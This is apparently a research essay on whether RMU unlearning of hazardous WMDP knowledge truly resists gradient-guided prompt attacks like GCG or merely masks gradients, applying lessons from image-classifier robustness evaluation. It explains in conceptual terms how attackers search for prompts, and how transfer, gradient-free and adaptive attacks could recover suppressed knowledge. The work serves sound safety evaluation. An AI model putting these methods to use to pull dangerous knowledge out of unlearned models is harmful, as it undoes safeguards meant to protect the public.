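# Gradient masking and the adversarial robustness of unlearned language models

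## Unlearning by disturbing a model's internal representations

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy. A person may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. Retraining without the data would solve the problem, but training a very large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers look for ways to edit the trained model instead. Safety researchers later took up unlearning because language models learn from web text that includes material on dangerous biology and breaking into computers, and a developer may want to offer a model without that knowledge.

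*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model's early layers to output a fixed random vector whenever a forbidden subject appears. RMU is the best-known method of representation-noising unlearning, a family of methods that suppress knowledge by corrupting a model's internal representations. The paper also reported that RMU withstood an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. There is more than one possible explanation for this. The knowledge may really be out of reach. Prompts that recover it may also exist, but the defence may have spoiled the gradients an attacker would use to find them, a failure known as gradient masking in research on image classifiers. Or the attack may have had the wrong objective.

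### Tokens, layers and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is its internal representation at that layer, which many papers call an "activation" or "hidden state". After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

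A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from some desired output. The gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity describes how the loss changes when that quantity changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights to move them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can leave a finished model's weights unchanged and take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if, for example, the vector of the fifth token shifted slightly. A typed prompt can only contain whole tokens, so the gradient only gives an estimate of which replacement token would lower the loss. Computing the gradient means working backwards from the output through every layer to the input, so a defence that alters an early layer also alters the gradient.

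The term "gradient masking" also appears in the name of an unrelated training technique. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which sets the weight gradients to zero in most of the network whenever the training text belongs to a target domain, so that only a small reserved set of weights learns from it. Developers can then delete those weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a related design in which a developer can switch the reserved modules on or off. These methods deliberately restrict which weights learn what, whereas the failure called gradient masking concerns gradients with respect to the input of a trained model.

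### Removing knowledge and making it unreachable

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes the goal of unlearning as a system that no longer "exhibit[s] or retain[s]" what a forget corpus contains and performs as before on everything else. A model may stop exhibiting knowledge that it still retains in its weights, if no prompt can elicit it.

Whether a developer needs removal or only unreachability depends on how people will use the model. Unreachability is enough for a company that serves a model over the internet and keeps the weights private, since its users can only send prompts. Anyone who publishes the weights needs removal, because a downloader can retrain the model or alter its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues designed RMU for served models. Its appeal over ordinary refusal training was that a user who talked the model out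 of refusing would find nothing to extract. But they conceded that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since the method changes only three layers.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set a stricter standard, under which unlearning has failed for safety purposes if even one method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by retraining on data that has little to do with the forbidden subject. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, go further and hold that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should recover it. Barez and colleagues doubt that even cleanly removing knowledge would take away a capability, because a model may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge that it keeps. They think unlearning is better suited to deleting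 identifiable records.

Removing knowledge from a model and keeping users from reaching it are different goals that call for different evidence. A prompt that recovers the knowledge shows that it is still present and that users can reach it. Recovering it by editing weights or activations shows only that it is still present. A failed prompt attack is much weaker evidence than either kind of recovery, and its value depends on how good the attack was.

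### The RMU loss

RMU trains a model for a few hundred extra steps on forget text and retain text. The forget text for biology consists of research papers used to write the test questions. The training excludes the questions themselves, so the model has to learn to react to the subject and can't just memorise them. The retain text consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered retain text closer to the forbidden subjects, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was plainly different from the forget text, because similar text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget.

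Let h(t) be the representation of token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) the representation of the same token at the same layer of the original model, which stays frozen. The loss has two terms:

forget loss = average over tokens t of the forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens t of the retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

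The squared double bars mean squared distance. The forget loss is therefore small when the representation of every token of forbidden text is close to one point, c·u, and the retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same representations as before.

The vector u has length 1 and random non-negative entries, and it encodes nothing about any subject. The training program draws it once, at the start, and uses it for every forbidden token. The scaling coefficient c sets the length of the target vector. An earlier version of the method steered representations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from the larger size of the vectors and that a random direction worked just as well. Their explanation is that later layers have difficulty processing such large inputs. The retain weight α sets how heavily training penalises changes to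 the representations of ordinary text. For Zephyr-7B, the small chat model used in most of this research, they chose c = 6.5 and α = 1200, so a squared deviation on retain text adds 1,200 times as much to the loss as an equal squared deviation from the target vector on forget text. For the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, c is 300.

In Zephyr-7B, the loss applies at layer 7, and training changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. All weights after layer 7 stay the same, which matters when judging whether the knowledge is gone.

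Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyse an idealised version of the result, in which the representation of any forbidden token equals c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question was. Dang and colleagues use this assumption and a linear approximation of the later layers to derive that the next-token logits scatter around a value that depends on c·u and not on the prompt. The spread depends on how steeply the later layers respond near c·u.

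Measurements on the real model come fairly close to the ideal, and the disturbance starts abruptly. Łucki and colleagues compared the representations of the tokens in one test question after layer 7. The first 22 looked ordinary. Starting with the 23rd, which was a fragment of a specialist word, nearly all of them pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The original model showed no such pattern. By the later layers, the similarity had dropped to about 0.3. Harmless questions can also trigger the disturbance. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sound advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes and ended in gibberish. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which each sentence the model writes on the subject adds more trigger words to the text it processes next.

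### WMDP, MMLU and recovered share

Li and colleagues published RMU together with a test of whether it works, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because publishing dangerous questions would do harm, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge instead. To check that the public questions were a good proxy, the team kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after RMU.

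Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so the model never has to write a sentence. A model that produces only gibberish can therefore still do well on WMDP, and one that regains its score under attack may be of no practical use to the attacker.

A method could also lower the WMDP score by wrecking the model altogether. To rule this out, researchers report accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. For Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues measured these scores on the public RMU version and on the original:

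| | Original | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions (WMDP-Bio) | 64.4% | 29.9% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Li and colleagues had obtained 63.7% and 31.2% on WMDP-Bio in their own runs, a difference too small to matter.

The MMLU figure somewhat understates how much harmless knowledge RMU suppresses, because few MMLU questions are close to the subjects being unlearned. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions. Diamant and colleagues had a language model write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions close to the WMDP topics. Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly before RMU and 47% after, in a run where its MMLU score changed by about one point. RMU evidently suppresses harmless biology knowledge related to the WMDP topics as well as the hazardous knowledge it targets.

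Zephyr-7B remains the usual test bed, although it dates from 2023 and, at seven billion parameters, is small by the standards of 2026. Diamant and colleagues used it in August 2026, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which appeared in November, again pairs it with WMDP and takes RMU as the baseline to outperform.

Raw accuracy under attack is awkward to compare across models that start from different scores. A more convenient measure is the recovered share:

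recovered share = (accuracy under attack − unlearned accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

If a hypothetical model scores 70% before unlearning and 30% after it, and an attack raises the score to 40%, the recovered share is (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 25%. An attack that doesn't raise the score has a recovered share of zero, and one that restores the original score has a share of 100%. For Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio, the denominator is 34.5 percentage points, so each point of accuracy corresponds to nearly 3 points of recovered share. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a score is a little over one point, so differences of 3 or 4 points in recovered share mean very little. The problem is worse for the cybersecurity questions, because RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's score on them by only about 16 points in the runs of Li and colleagues. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because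 this smaller gap makes the cybersecurity results volatile.

Two other methods, neither of which injects noise, serve as comparisons. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that penalises the model for assigning probability to the correct answers in the forget set. Direct preference optimization (DPO), used here to represent ordinary safety training, teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a correct answer. Łucki and colleagues used NPO and DPO to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 29.5% and 27.9% respectively, close to RMU's result, but both methods reduced general ability more than RMU did, with MMLU scores of 52.1% and 49.7%.

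### How an attacker searches for a prompt

Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023, originally as a way to bypass refusal training. The attacker takes a question that the model refuses to answer and adds a string of tokens, which need not make sense to a human reader. The attacker also chooses a target, typically the opening words of a compliant reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, so a lower loss means the target is more likely.

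In each round of the search, the attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token of the added string. If the current token in some position has the vector a, a possible replacement has the vector b, and the gradient at that position is g, then the swap changes the loss by an estimated g·(b − a). A single backward pass provides this estimate for every vocabulary entry in every position. The attacker shortlists the swaps with the largest predicted fall in loss, runs the model on a sample of them to find the true loss, and keeps the best one.

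Running the model on the shortlist corrects small errors in the estimates, but it cannot make up for estimates that carry no information, because the shortlist is then no better than a random draw from hundreds of thousands of possible swaps. For GCG to work, raising the probability of the target words must also go together with bringing the knowledge back. RMU could disrupt both the estimates and this link between target and knowledge. It sends nearly all forbidden text to one point at layer 7, and the backward computation from target to prompt runs through that layer.

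GCG is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees the model's weights, activations and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which include logits as well as text in the setting Li and colleagues had in mind for RMU. Diamant and colleagues, for example, classify two attacks as black-box in which one language model writes and refines the prompts while another judges the replies. An outside auditor can run black-box tests on a deployed product, but *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that these tests are less thorough and make it harder to diagnose what went wrong.

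Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks do not use the defended model's gradients, so spoiling those gradients does not hinder them. A transfer attack optimises a prompt on one model and uses it on another, so the attacker needs full access to the first model but only needs to send prompts to the second. A gradient-free attack computes no gradients on any model and searches by trial and error, by rules or by using model outputs. It can still require white-box access, for example if the attacker reads the model's activations to decide which word to change.

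## Gradient masking and the tests for it

Researchers working on image classifiers had to interpret failed attacks years before anyone tried to make language models unlearn dangerous biology. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The usual attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A fixed limit on the total change, called the attack budget, keeps the picture looking the same. One common budget lets each pixel value change by at most 3.1% of its range.

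### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers of each had argued that it withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues kept to the designers' budgets and broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, with an attack that worked 45% of the time. The two defences they could not break used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. The better of the two labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly.

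Training can mask a model's gradients by accident. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from a defence's design, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no proper derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the pixel. The attacker can get around this by running the defence unchanged on the forward pass and substituting a similar but smooth function on the backward pass. The encoding's designers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. This attack cut accuracy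 to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence does something random each time it runs, such as resizing and padding the image by random amounts. Each gradient then reflects only one random draw, but an attacker can average gradients over many draws. The resizing defence's designers had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

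Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that pass the input through a very long chain of computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image. Computing the gradient backwards through the chain multiplies many factors, and the product shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous. An attacker can avoid the chain by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

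RMU doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A finished RMU model consists of ordinary differentiable layers and runs deterministically. The closest match is a vanishing gradient, but with a different cause. If replacing a token barely changes the representation at layer 7, little information about the token can travel back through that layer. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in practice.

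### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
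3. An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could swap the picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so a solution always exists and any shortfall is a failure of the search.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. If 100,000 random points within the budget include a success, an attack that follows useful gradients should have found one too.
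5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every alteration that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so success should rise.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made on another model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Masking and real protection can also occur together. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) treat failed white-box attacks combined with successful black-box attacks as a strong indication of masking. If white-box attacks fail and black-box attacks succeed only moderately, they infer that the defence has made the model somewhat more robust and has hidden some of the remaining weaknesses.

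### What a thorough evaluation includes

The five signs help an evaluator notice that an attack has gone wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a longer checklist for designing attacks that are less likely to go wrong. It starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker should know how the defence works, as in cryptography, where designers keep the key secret but not the method. The evaluator then needs to use that knowledge to build an adaptive attack. Running an existing attack with its default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against other defences.

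Several items on the checklist test whether the attack had a fair chance:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- The search should start from several random points, and ten or more have worked well in the past.
- The evaluator should also try gradient-free attacks, and transfer attacks from a model as similar as possible to the defended one. There should be very few images on which gradient-free attacks succeed and gradient-based attacks fail.
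- A new attack should first prove itself on a model that is known to be breakable.
- Results should count an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, because averages for each attack can hide the fact that different attacks succeed on different images.

Carlini and colleagues warn that these items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would pass them all, and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

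Later work supported the warning. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of them from leading conferences using only known techniques, and lowered the accuracy of every one substantially below what its designers had reported. The designers had often reused someone else's adaptive attack on an earlier defence.

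One of the thirteen defenses masked its gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the k largest values and set the rest to zero. Changing the image by less than 0.1% changed which values were kept, so the loss had flat stretches separated by jumps, and the gradient described only the current stretch. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0%, or 0.16% with adversarial training.

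Another defence survived its original tests mainly because the attack used an unsuitable loss, not because of bad gradients. The defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores then changed in an unusual way. The standard attack makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label, but abnormal confidence could trigger rejection, so better optimisation would have made the examples easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if minimising it perfectly doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. They replaced the standard loss with one that made the altered image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images in one setting. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

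This second case is an objective mismatch, which none of the five signs is designed to detect. The remedy is also different, because the attacker has to change the target rather than how it computes gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues also give a reason not to conclude much from failed transfer attacks. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same architecture can represent images quite differently. A successful transfer attack is good evidence against a defence, but an attack may fail only because its source model was unsuitable.

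### A defence that showed none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) names several papers that did so and provides a counterexample.

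Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its designers had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues trained a standard image network with and without the noise on 100 classes of photographs, using adversarial training in both cases. They then ran a ten-step gradient attack in its ordinary form and, for the noisy network, in a form that averages 25 noisy gradients at each step. At the larger of the two budgets they tested, one version of the defence gave these accuracies:

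| | Ordinary attack | Attack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Network without noise | 50.9% | not needed |
| Network with noise | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise appears to add nearly 10 points of robustness under the ordinary attack, but under the averaged attack the network is about 6 points worse than one without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the standard tests, and concede that some masking could escape even that. Averaging over a model's randomness would not help evaluate RMU, which has none. The result still matters here because a model that shows none of the five signs may be masking its gradients in a way that doesn't produce them.

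### From pixels to tokens

All of these tests assume that inputs vary smoothly and that gradient attacks work well on undefended models. Neither assumption holds for text. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change the token "virus" slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often text attacks miss prompts that are known to exist. They used GPT-2, an early language model with no safety training or other defence. They placed huge numbers of different token strings in front of each of several Wikipedia passages and recorded which token the model produced next. They kept cases where a particular continuation appeared about once in a million tries, so each test had at least one known solution. ARCA and GBDA, two of the leading white-box search methods of the time, solved 11.1%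 and 3.1% of the tests.

Brute force had found solutions that the attacks missed, which on an image classifier would be the fourth warning sign of gradient masking. But GPT-2 had no defence that could have masked its gradients. Some of the signs can appear in text models because searching over tokens is hard, so each one needs adjusting for text.

Budget is the hardest idea to carry over. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attacks on language models have no natural limit comparable to a maximum change per pixel, because any prompt that draws out forbidden content counts as a failure of the model. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens the attacker controls. In the GPT-2 experiment, allowing ten times as many tokens raised ARCA's success from 11.1% to 30.6% and GBDA's from 3.1% to 9.5%, the direction expected under the fifth sign. But a longer string takes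 longer to search, so success could fall even without gradient masking if an evaluator adds tokens but not steps.

An evaluation should also give the attack enough computing time, which means checking that its success has stopped rising as the number of steps grows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the usual GCG run as 500 steps with 512 trial prompts at each, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. They argue that an evaluation should not artificially cap the attacker's computing power, and that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues take the same view of defences for images, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

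The third sign, an unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time, is much weaker evidence of gradient masking in an unlearned model. With images, a successful attack is certain to exist, but an unlearned model may have lost the knowledge, in which case even the best prompt should fail. An unlimited prompt can also succeed by containing the answer, as can an embedding attack, which sets the input vectors to any values. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which exposes no new weakness. The test only makes sense if the prompt carries no information about the answer, and the ceiling should be the original model's accuracy, or 100% if the score is the share of that accuracy recovered.

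For the first sign, one step could mean a single round of GCG, but this is a poor match for a single step on an image, which changes every pixel at once and follows the gradient without checking the loss. GCG, introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, swaps one token per round, after checking the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version that uses predicted gradients, which need not be exact because of this check. Even with useless gradients, GCG can make some progress, because it still tries hundreds of swaps per round and keeps the best.

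That feature of GCG suggests a more direct test for masking. An evaluator can run the attack twice, once with candidates chosen by the gradient and once with the same number chosen at random. If the gradient's candidates don't lower the loss more than the random ones, the gradient isn't helping the search. The evaluator should repeat the comparison on a model without the defence, because Rando and colleagues describe searches over tokens as close to random search even in ordinary conditions.

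This comparison also suggests a workable form of random search, which starts from one string, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Drawing whole strings at random is hopeless, because even a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens gives 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. Beam search is another gradient-free option. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a version that builds the prompt one token at a time from the model's own predictions and keeps several of the best partial prompts at each stage. The researchers used it to choose starting points for a GCG-style search on an undefended model, because they had found that GCG's success depended strongly on where it began. A single failed GCG run may therefore reflect an unlucky start, and the advice to restart from several points matters at least as much for text as for images.

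The second sign, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, needs the most caution. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend other methods. Rando and colleagues observe that the best attacks on language models now often come from human experts. So black-box attacks often beat GCG even on models without gradient masking. The result becomes informative when the evaluator runs the same two attacks on a comparison model that hides the same knowledge in another way, such as by refusing to answer. Masking becomes a much better explanation if the gradient attack does well on the comparison model but badly on the unlearned one, while the black-box attack does well on both.

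Multiple-choice scoring creates a further problem that image researchers did not face. Counting a question as recovered if any attack gets it right makes sense when lucky successes are rare, but a random guess on WMDP is right a quarter of the time. Ten attacks that each guessed independently would together answer 94% of the questions correctly. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing attack prompts on one set of questions and scoring them on another. This also stops an attack from succeeding by learning which letter to push the model towards.

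### Three explanations of a failed attack

A gradient-guided search for a prompt that recovers the knowledge can fail for three reasons, any of which could explain RMU's resistance. There may be no such prompt, the gradients may hide it, or the attack may have the wrong objective or be poorly tuned. The defence has worked only in the first case. Every other prompt attack should then fail too, including attacks that use no gradients, prompts transferred from other models and searches with a better loss. An evaluator can't run every possible attack, so the failure of good attacks can make this explanation more plausible but can't prove it.

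The other two both predict that some attack will succeed, so they are hard to tell apart. One possible test is to keep using gradients but change the loss. If the new attack works, the original objective could have been at fault, but the new loss could also have gotten around gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues mention this use of a different loss function in their 2019 checklist. For instance, a loss that compares representations at an early layer needs no gradient from the layers after it, so it may succeed by avoiding the layers where the useful signal disappears.

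A better way to separate them is to take a prompt that does recover the knowledge, found by any method, and compute its loss under the original attack's objective. If the loss is lower than anything the original attack reached, the objective favoured a working prompt and the search failed to find it. The cause could be masked gradients, too few steps or a bad starting point, and comparing gradient-chosen candidates with random ones helps to decide between them. If the working prompt's loss is no lower than that of the failed prompts, the objective did not favour the prompt that worked, and a perfect search might have failed too. Even without a working prompt, an objective mismatch can show up when an attack makes its target words very likely but still recovers no knowledge. More than one of these problems can affect the same attack.

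For the same reason, a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. A system is robust if no attack of a certain kind works, so a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, provided the attack stays within the threat model and the gain is larger than guessing would produce. A failed attack rules out only itself and others much like it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little evidence, because whatever stops one is likely to stop the rest.

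In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2 and also used them to try to make Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, produce toxic words. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna. Because the same attacks had missed so many known solutions on GPT-2, the researchers did not conclude that Vicuna was robust, and conjectured that a better attack would break models of this kind. The following month, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which drew 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna on a related task. GCG is now a standard test for new defences, and its own failures need the same scrutiny. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language-model defences, adapting their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero.

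## The first claim: gradient-guided prompts fail against RMU

The first evidence that GCG fails against RMU came from Li and colleagues, who tested two WMDP questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, on the chat model Yi-34B. They reworded both questions so that the original model refused to answer. They also removed the four answer options and let the model write freely, because GCG needs a target several tokens long. The target was a phrase that restated the question as the beginning of an answer. GCG then searched for a 20-token string to add after the question.

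GCG needed fewer than 50 steps to overcome the original model's refusal and obtain the answer. On the RMU version, the search ran for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100 GPU, and the model still wrote gibberish. For the biology question, the output began with the first words of the target phrase and then turned into gibberish. The team had also run the attack on an earlier version of the method, where it failed and neither output began with the target phrase.

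### What two failures can show

Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and describe its outcome as "a signal towards the resilience of RMU". In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that unlearned knowledge "cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks". Later in 2024, Dang and colleagues cited the same experiment as demonstrating "strong robustness".

The experiment had some strengths. The attack worked on the original model with the same questions, so a broken implementation can't explain the failure against RMU. It also ran for 2,500 steps, five times the number that Nasr and colleagues describe as usual. But the original model was easier to attack with GCG because it still represented the questions normally and just declined to answer them. The attack only had to change how the reply began, and the model could then answer the question.

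Two questions are a very small sample. Even if GCG could break RMU on half of all such questions, it would fail on both of the two tested a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The test also produced no WMDP score under attack, which is needed to calculate a recovered share. Although the team knew exactly how RMU worked, they used standard GCG, with the usual kind of target and the usual position for the added tokens, rather than the adaptive attack that Carlini and colleagues' checklist recommends.

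GCG is a little odd as a test of RMU because it gives the attacker more access than the threat model allows. Li and colleagues designed RMU for served models, whose users see only tokens and logits. Without gradients, these users can't run GCG on the served model. Some can also finetune the model through the provider's interface, but the provider applies RMU after any such finetuning, so the threat model excludes finetuning an already unlearned model.

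A failed attack is normally more reassuring when the attacker had access to gradients, because an attacker with less access should do no better. This reasoning doesn't hold if RMU masks its gradients, because access to them then helps little, and masking doesn't hinder a user who never had them.

One of the paper's authors later said that the team had examined only probing and GCG because they were thinking mainly of attackers who finetune a model through a provider's interface. Probing means training a simple classifier to predict the answer from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing. Probing doesn't change the prompt, so GCG was the only prompt attack tested for the original claim.

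### The case for near-zero gradients

Dang and colleagues tried to explain GCG's failure mathematically. In their analysis, an attacker with white-box access adds tokens to a forbidden question to lower a loss J, which measures how unlikely the target answer is.

The derivation begins by splitting the network in two at the layer where RMU applies its loss. Let h be everything up to and including that layer, and g everything after it. The attacker's loss for a prompt x is then

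loss = J(g(h(x)))

GCG ranks possible swaps by the gradient of this loss with respect to eᵢ, a vector with a 1 for the token currently in position i and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the most negative gradient values are the most promising replacements.

Substituting the idealised representation of forbidden text, c·u plus a small error ε, for h(x) gives

gradient for token i ≈ gradient of J(g(c·u + ε)) with respect to eᵢ

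Neither c nor u depends on the prompt. If ε were zero, the loss would be the same for every forbidden prompt, and its gradient would be zero. Dang and colleagues argue that ε approaches zero as unlearning becomes more accurate, so the gradient is close to zero for every token. GCG then receives "unreliable, uninformative gradient signals" and chooses poor replacement tokens.

### Robustness or masking

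Dang and colleagues regard this as a strength. They say RMU defends the model by making the attacker miscalculate the gradient, so that an attack takes more effort, and they list better adversarial robustness among their contributions. The extra effort may be real. On Yi-34B, GCG ran for at least 50 times as many steps as it had needed on the original model and still failed, and an attacker with limited compute might well give up.

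Athalye and colleagues would have called this mechanism gradient masking. It closely resembles the vanishing gradients they found in image defences in 2018, and their objection also applies here, that the attack becomes harder only for attackers who follow the gradient, while others can search by different means.

The objection is stronger for RMU than it was for many image classifiers. Users of a served model don't have its gradients, and anyone who does can also retrain the model or alter its activations. Masking mainly hinders someone who has the weights but still wants a working prompt, for instance to optimise it on a public copy and then use it on a served model. Dang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, where they write that their analysis covers white-box attacks, whereas people can reach the leading commercial models only through an interface and mostly attack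 them as black boxes.

A near-zero gradient does not prove masking, however. If no change to the prompt could bring the knowledge back, the loss would be flat everywhere and a zero gradient would be accurate. The gradient is misleading only if a working prompt exists beyond the flat region. The derivation, which also has gaps, can't show whether such a prompt exists because it describes the loss only near one forbidden prompt.

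### A small error can have a steep slope

The most serious gap is the step from a small ε to a small gradient. Since c·u is constant, the chain rule gives

gradient for token i = (rate at which ε changes with eᵢ) × (slope of J∘g at c·u + ε)

where J∘g is the loss as a function of the representation that enters the later layers. The size of ε doesn't appear as a factor. What matters is how quickly ε changes, and a quantity can be tiny everywhere and still change very quickly. The function 0.01·sin(1000s) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 10·cos(1000s), which reaches 10.

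RMU's training doesn't rule this out. The forget loss, which *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) also describes, rewards only closeness to c·u. A model whose representations stayed near c·u but shifted sharply with every change of token could have a very low forget loss.

A finished RMU model is deterministic, so ε is a function of the prompt. Any information about which forbidden question the user asked must reach the later layers through ε, and so must anything a gradient could reveal. Dang and colleagues hide this dependence by modeling ε as a random draw from a normal distribution, which has no dependence on the prompt to differentiate.

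The other factor in the product, the slope of the later layers, could also be large. The same authors' explanation of why RMU models write nonsense relies on this slope to scatter the logits. They add that a larger c could make the later layers' response more variable and the logits more random. A steep slope amplifies any variation in ε, so their explanation counts against the claim that the gradient vanishes.

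Their measurements are consistent with this. They had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU, these logits were lower and more concentrated than in the original model, but they still varied visibly. If every representation were exactly c·u, the logits would all be identical.

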